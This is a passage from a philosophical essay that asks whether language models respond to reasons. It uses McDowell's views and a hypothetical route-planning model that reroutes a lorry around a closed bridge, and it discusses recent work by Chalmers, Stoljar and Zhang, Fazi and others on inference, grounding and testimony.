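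As for initiation, McDowell conceded in Münster that a dog that rolls over on command has acquired a second nature. So training can produce a second nature without producing any responsiveness to reasons. Post-training rewards a model for answers that people like, much as trainers reward dogs and parents reward children, so the use of rewards alone doesn't show whether the model has learned to recognise a reason.

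McDowell also compared learning to respond to reasons with puberty, since both are part of how human beings normally mature. Machines don't mature in this way, but he made the comparison to show that responding to reasons isn't supernatural, not to settle who can do it. In another reply he said that our idea of a thinker starts from ourselves and the people we can talk to, and extends as far as mutual understanding does, which doesn't exclude machines in advance.

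### The closed bridge

Suppose a haulage firm uses a language model to plan routes. At eight, a dispatcher writes that the bridge is open, and the model sends a lorry that way. At nine, the model fetches a traffic camera picture that shows barriers across the road. It writes "The bridge is closed" and sends the lorry through the tunnel instead.

One can describe this in purely causal terms. The camera turns light into numbers, and a network turns the numbers into vectors of the kind the model uses for words. The model's layers combine these with the vectors for the dispatcher's message, which makes "closed" a more probable next token than "open". The harness then parses the output as a command and changes the route.

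One can also describe it in terms of reasons, by saying that the model believed the dispatcher, then saw barriers across the road, recognised that a new picture is better evidence than an hour-old message, and changed its mind.

McDowell can't use the causal description to show that the rational one is unnecessary. In Münster he said that an event falls under a law of nature only under some description, and that another description of the same event may make sense of it by reasons. He also found it plausible that natural laws govern the machinery underlying human thought. If a lorry driver brakes when she sees the barriers, a physiologist could trace what happened in her nerves, and she would still have braked because the bridge was closed. McDowell admitted that there might be more to say about how free judgement relates to such machinery, but that problem concerns drivers as much as models.

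To support the rational description, one would need evidence that the model responds to what the picture shows about the bridge. Rerouting one lorry isn't enough, because a model that had merely learned to reroute whenever a picture contains barriers would do the same. Changing the case can separate the two:

| Change to the case | A model that responds to reasons | A model that has learned only the barrier cue |
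|---|---|---|
| The picture has last week's date on it | Looks for a newer picture | Reroutes the lorry |
| The picture shows a different bridge | Keeps the lorry on its route | Reroutes the lorry |
| Another lorry is due to cross later | Considers whether to reroute that one too | Leaves the second lorry alone |
| The dispatcher explains that "open" meant raised for ships | Sees that the message and the picture agree | Still treats them as conflicting |

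The last case is the most demanding because the model has to revise how it understood a word rather than how far it trusts the dispatcher. A drawbridge that is open to ships is closed to lorries, so the dispatcher was right and the model misunderstood him.

A sceptic can always suppose that training supplied a separate cue for each of these cases. This becomes less plausible as the cases become more unusual and the model still does what a sensible person would. Researchers could also alter the internal state that carries the information about the barriers, to check whether the route and the model's stated reason change together. If only the route changed, the stated reason would be poor evidence of why the model acted.

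Xie and Alanwar ran experiments of roughly this kind on six models that take both images and text. They made the two sources disagree and compared each model with an ideal observer, which weights each source according to its reliability. The models adjusted the weight they gave each source in the right direction, but only 11 to 82 per cent as much as the ideal observer would. Many answers copied the text. A model that does this might keep sending lorries to the bridge because the dispatcher had said it was open.

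Xie and Alanwar also tested two kinds of robot controller. The first carried out the instructed task in 97 per cent of trials when only the instruction identified the task. In scenes whose layout also identified the task, it never followed an instruction that conflicted with the layout. The second followed the conflicting instruction in 28 per cent of those trials and completed neither task in 42 per cent. A human assistant might also stop listening to instructions that always told her the obvious, but one would expect her to notice if they changed.

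These results show that a model given a second source of information won't necessarily use it. Even a model that weighted its sources perfectly might not be responding to reasons. The human visual system does much that resembles inference, but nobody supposes that a person makes those inferences just by seeing, as Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) point out in *How LLMs Might Think*. So part of a system can weigh evidence without the system as a whole making a judgement.

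### What acting adds

A model that can act can seek evidence beyond what it is given. The routing model could turn the camera, fetch a later picture or ask the dispatcher how he knows. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that this kind of interaction matters and a physical body doesn't.

They define an intelligent system as one that has motivation, can predict, understands causes, and learns from experience. Prediction needs no grounding, they say, because a purely statistical model can predict language extremely well. The other three require symbols with a consistent connection to something outside them, but that can be a digital environment. Their example is a language model, running on a server, that tries to earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. It keeps notes in files, writes its own tools, sells small programs online, and does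 more of whatever pays best. A cooperative human follows its instructions when a website blocks automated visitors.

Ma and Narayanan argue persuasively that intelligence, as they define it, doesn't require a body. But they allow that an uncaring algorithm that only does as instructed could be intelligent, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether the agent makes judgements. They also claim that interaction solves the problem of the Chinese room. This is close to the robot reply, and Searle could answer it as he answered that.

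Their notion of grounding is also broader than McDowell's notion of a reason, because it includes the ratings people give a model's answers in post-training. A rating can change a model without giving it any reason to think differently. Acting is more relevant to whether a system is ready to revise. If the routing model requested a second picture when the first was old or blurred, but not when it was clear, that would be better evidence for the rational description than the change of route.

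### Inference or association

Stoljar and Zhang (2024) would deny that the model had changed its mind. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, they argue that thinkers are by nature rational, and that ChatGPT, if it thinks, is not rational because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. They conclude that it doesn't think. Gottlieb and colleagues explain that Stoljar and Zhang count a thinker as rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference as correct if the premises entail or support the conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang think a language model's inferences would fail this test because its premises would all be about words.

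Gottlieb and colleagues reject the claim that every thinker is rational. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's work still takes the student to have made an inference. Inferring is a way of thinking, so someone who infers badly is still thinking.

This is right about ordinary mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang were considering a system that never responds correctly to its evidence. If a child answers her sums with numbers that never have anything to do with the questions, it is doubtful that she is doing arithmetic. Davidson's principle of charity supports the same conclusion. Their claim about the model's premises is weaker. If training has given some of the routing model's states the function of representing barriers, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory might allow, then the model has a premise about the road, and that premise supports its conclusion.

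Gottlieb and colleagues think that if language models have mental states at all, they probably think only by association, as when "salt" brings "pepper" to mind. They propose to distinguish association from inference by what can change each. A woman who was once ill after eating oysters may feel sick at the thought of them even though she knows a virus was to blame. Evidence doesn't break the association, but a series of pleasant meals might. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that a model's transitions between states change only in the ways associations do.

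The bridge case seems to be a counterexample. Telling the routing model "That picture is from last week" may change its conclusion without further training. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the sentence is just another cue, and that training has associated the new combination of cues with a different output. The more unusual the combination, the more this reply depends on the model's ability to extend its associations to cases unlike any in its training.

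At that point the dispute depends on what an inference is. Cameron Buckner, whose view Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, thinks inference is a refined form of association. In his example, some lions have learned that a giraffe, normally too dangerous to attack, is safe to hunt when it is stuck in a sandy riverbed. He thinks a lioness makes an inference when she recognises a new situation as being of this kind. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum instead require a rule, built into the mind, that applies to thoughts because of their form. Paul Boghossian requires the thinker to *take* the premises to support the conclusion.

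Buckner's theory would most readily count the routing model as inferring. Boghossian's comes closest to McDowell's idea of judgement, because it would require the model to treat the barriers as supporting the conclusion that the bridge is closed. Recognising that the scene resembles earlier scenes of closed bridges would not be enough.

### Thinking without senses

The routing model has a camera, but a thinker may not need senses at all. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, defends the possibility of a *pure thinker*, a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and lacks even mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a floating man who comes into existence fully formed in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they don't touch. The man still affirms that he exists, but he isn't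 quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

Chalmers imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. We seem able to conceive of such a system, and he thinks this is a reason to accept that it is possible unless we find something that rules it out. He considers several theories that might, including theories on which concepts depend on the senses, the surroundings or the body. In each case he finds it much more plausible that some thought depends on these things than that all thought does. The concept of red may well involve the senses, for example, but it is hard to see why the concept of two must.

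A pure thinker could also have some thoughts about the world outside it. It could think that something causes its thoughts, or that there are quantities related by certain laws. Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker couldn't fully grasp what red is, or think "that one" about an object in front of it. It probably couldn't think about Barack Obama or water either, except through descriptions.

McDowell can accept that a pure thinker has thoughts about arithmetic, since his argument concerns thoughts about the world we meet in experience. The thought that something causes its thoughts is a harder case for him. Chalmers says that a pure thinker able to observe its own thoughts might find patterns in them and form theories about their causes. It would then have some evidence for its judgements, so it is unclear that they would be moves in a self-contained game. If it couldn't observe its thoughts,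 its speculations might still be true or false, but it is hard to see what could count for or against them from its own point of view. Chalmers would still call them thoughts, but McDowell couldn't say that they had empirical content without giving up his claim that only reasons make thought answerable to the world.

Language models do have inputs, so Chalmers compares them with a *pure thinker/talker*, which can receive and produce language but has no other senses. This is much like the thinker at the end of the telegraph line. After enough messages about Obama, it could think about him, just as people can who know of him only from newspapers. It would still understand "red" only partly. Chalmers argues only that a lack of senses is no reason to deny that language models think, and doesn't claim that they are pure thinker/talkers. He adds that GPT-4 typically did about as well on standard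 exams without image input as with it, which suggests that pictures add little to tasks set entirely in words.

### Being told

Without a camera, the routing model might have received news of the closure in a second message, "The police have just shut the bridge." For a human planner, that message would be as good a reason to change the route as a picture.

Chalmers describes a cautious way for a thinker/talker to learn from messages. If someone sends it the words "I am conscious", it can know at least that it has received those words. It can then look for patterns in its inputs and form theories about what produces them. He says that whether it could also know that someone else is conscious depends on how testimony works.

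In *Knowledge by Hearsay* (1993), McDowell argued that people can learn from testimony more directly. A tourist who asks a resident the way to the cathedral can come to know where it is by being told, without inferring it from premises about how often residents tell the truth. She must still be alert to signs that something is wrong with the answer. If a machine could understand a message in this way, the message could give it a reason to believe something about a bridge.

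When training changes a model's parameters to make a sentence more probable, the model has no opportunity to consider the sentence and reject it. In this respect training resembles the drug that makes a man believe it is raining. The dispatcher's message, by contrast, is in the model's input, along with its date, the camera picture and any later messages. The model can compare them, so the message at least could be a reason.

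The comparison between training and a drug is a little unfair, however. Few people remember who first told them that Paris is in France, and most believed it before they could have assessed the evidence. The belief is still answerable to reasons, because an adult can question it and would give it up if she had good reason to. McDowell also thinks that people become able to recognise reasons in the first place through their upbringing. Training might similarly give a model beliefs and the ability to revise them, even though the training itself gave it no reason for anything.

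But the revision may not last. Suppose a model believes from its training that Lagos is the capital of Nigeria. A user shows it a recent atlas, and it accepts the correction. The next day, in a new conversation, it gives Lagos as the answer again, because reading the atlas did not change its parameters. This falls short of a *standing* readiness to revise. A harness that saves notes can help, as a notebook helps someone with severe memory loss. Such a person can still judge for good reasons while she remembers them. Similarly, the model may still have made a judgement when it accepted the correction, even though it has no lasting memory of it.

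Sparrow et al. (2025) raise a different problem in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that only a moral agent can give and evaluate reasons. They follow Brandom in treating an assertion as an action for which the speaker is responsible, and report a near consensus that machines aren't moral agents and can't be held responsible for the consequences of their outputs. If so, a machine can't give testimony or evaluate anyone else's.

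McDowell also describes judging as an exercise of "responsible freedom", but he needn't mean responsibility for consequences. If a five-year-old tells a driver that the bridge is open and the driver has an accident, nobody would hold the child liable. Someone can still tell the child that she should have looked at the barriers, and she may understand why. A machine could be responsible for its judgements in this limited way without being a moral agent. To show that a machine was responsible in this way, we would need evidence that it understood the criticism and didn't just produce a suitable apology.

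### A world within

Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, starts from Kant, as McDowell does, but reaches a very different view. Kant used *synthesis* to mean combining representations into a unity. Fazi argues that language models also perform a kind of synthesis, in which the unity belongs to a structure, not to a self. She thinks they produce real language, not an imitation of it, and build "a representational world within" instead of referring to the world. She leaves open whether they understand anything.

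In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson objects that there is only one world and that generative AI intervenes in it. He draws on Davidson's argument that we can't make sense of a conceptual scheme wholly untranslatable into ours. Fazi replies that Davidson misrepresented Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, whom he was criticising. She reads them as holding that differences between frameworks can make direct comparison impossible in places without preventing communication or making reality relative to a framework.

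McDowell is closer to Denson here. He told his critics in Münster that Davidson's argument was right in spirit, and that any outlook we can recognise as different from ours must be able, in principle, to merge with it. He would also ask Fazi what constrains the model's synthesis. For Kant, the understanding combines material that comes from outside it, through the senses.

Before the camera picture of the closed bridge arrived, the model's representation of the route was perfectly unified. The picture introduced a conflict, and a search for unity could explain why the model tried to remove it. But the model could have restored unity just as well by deciding that the camera was broken and keeping the lorry on its route, which would have been a mistake only because the bridge was actually closed.
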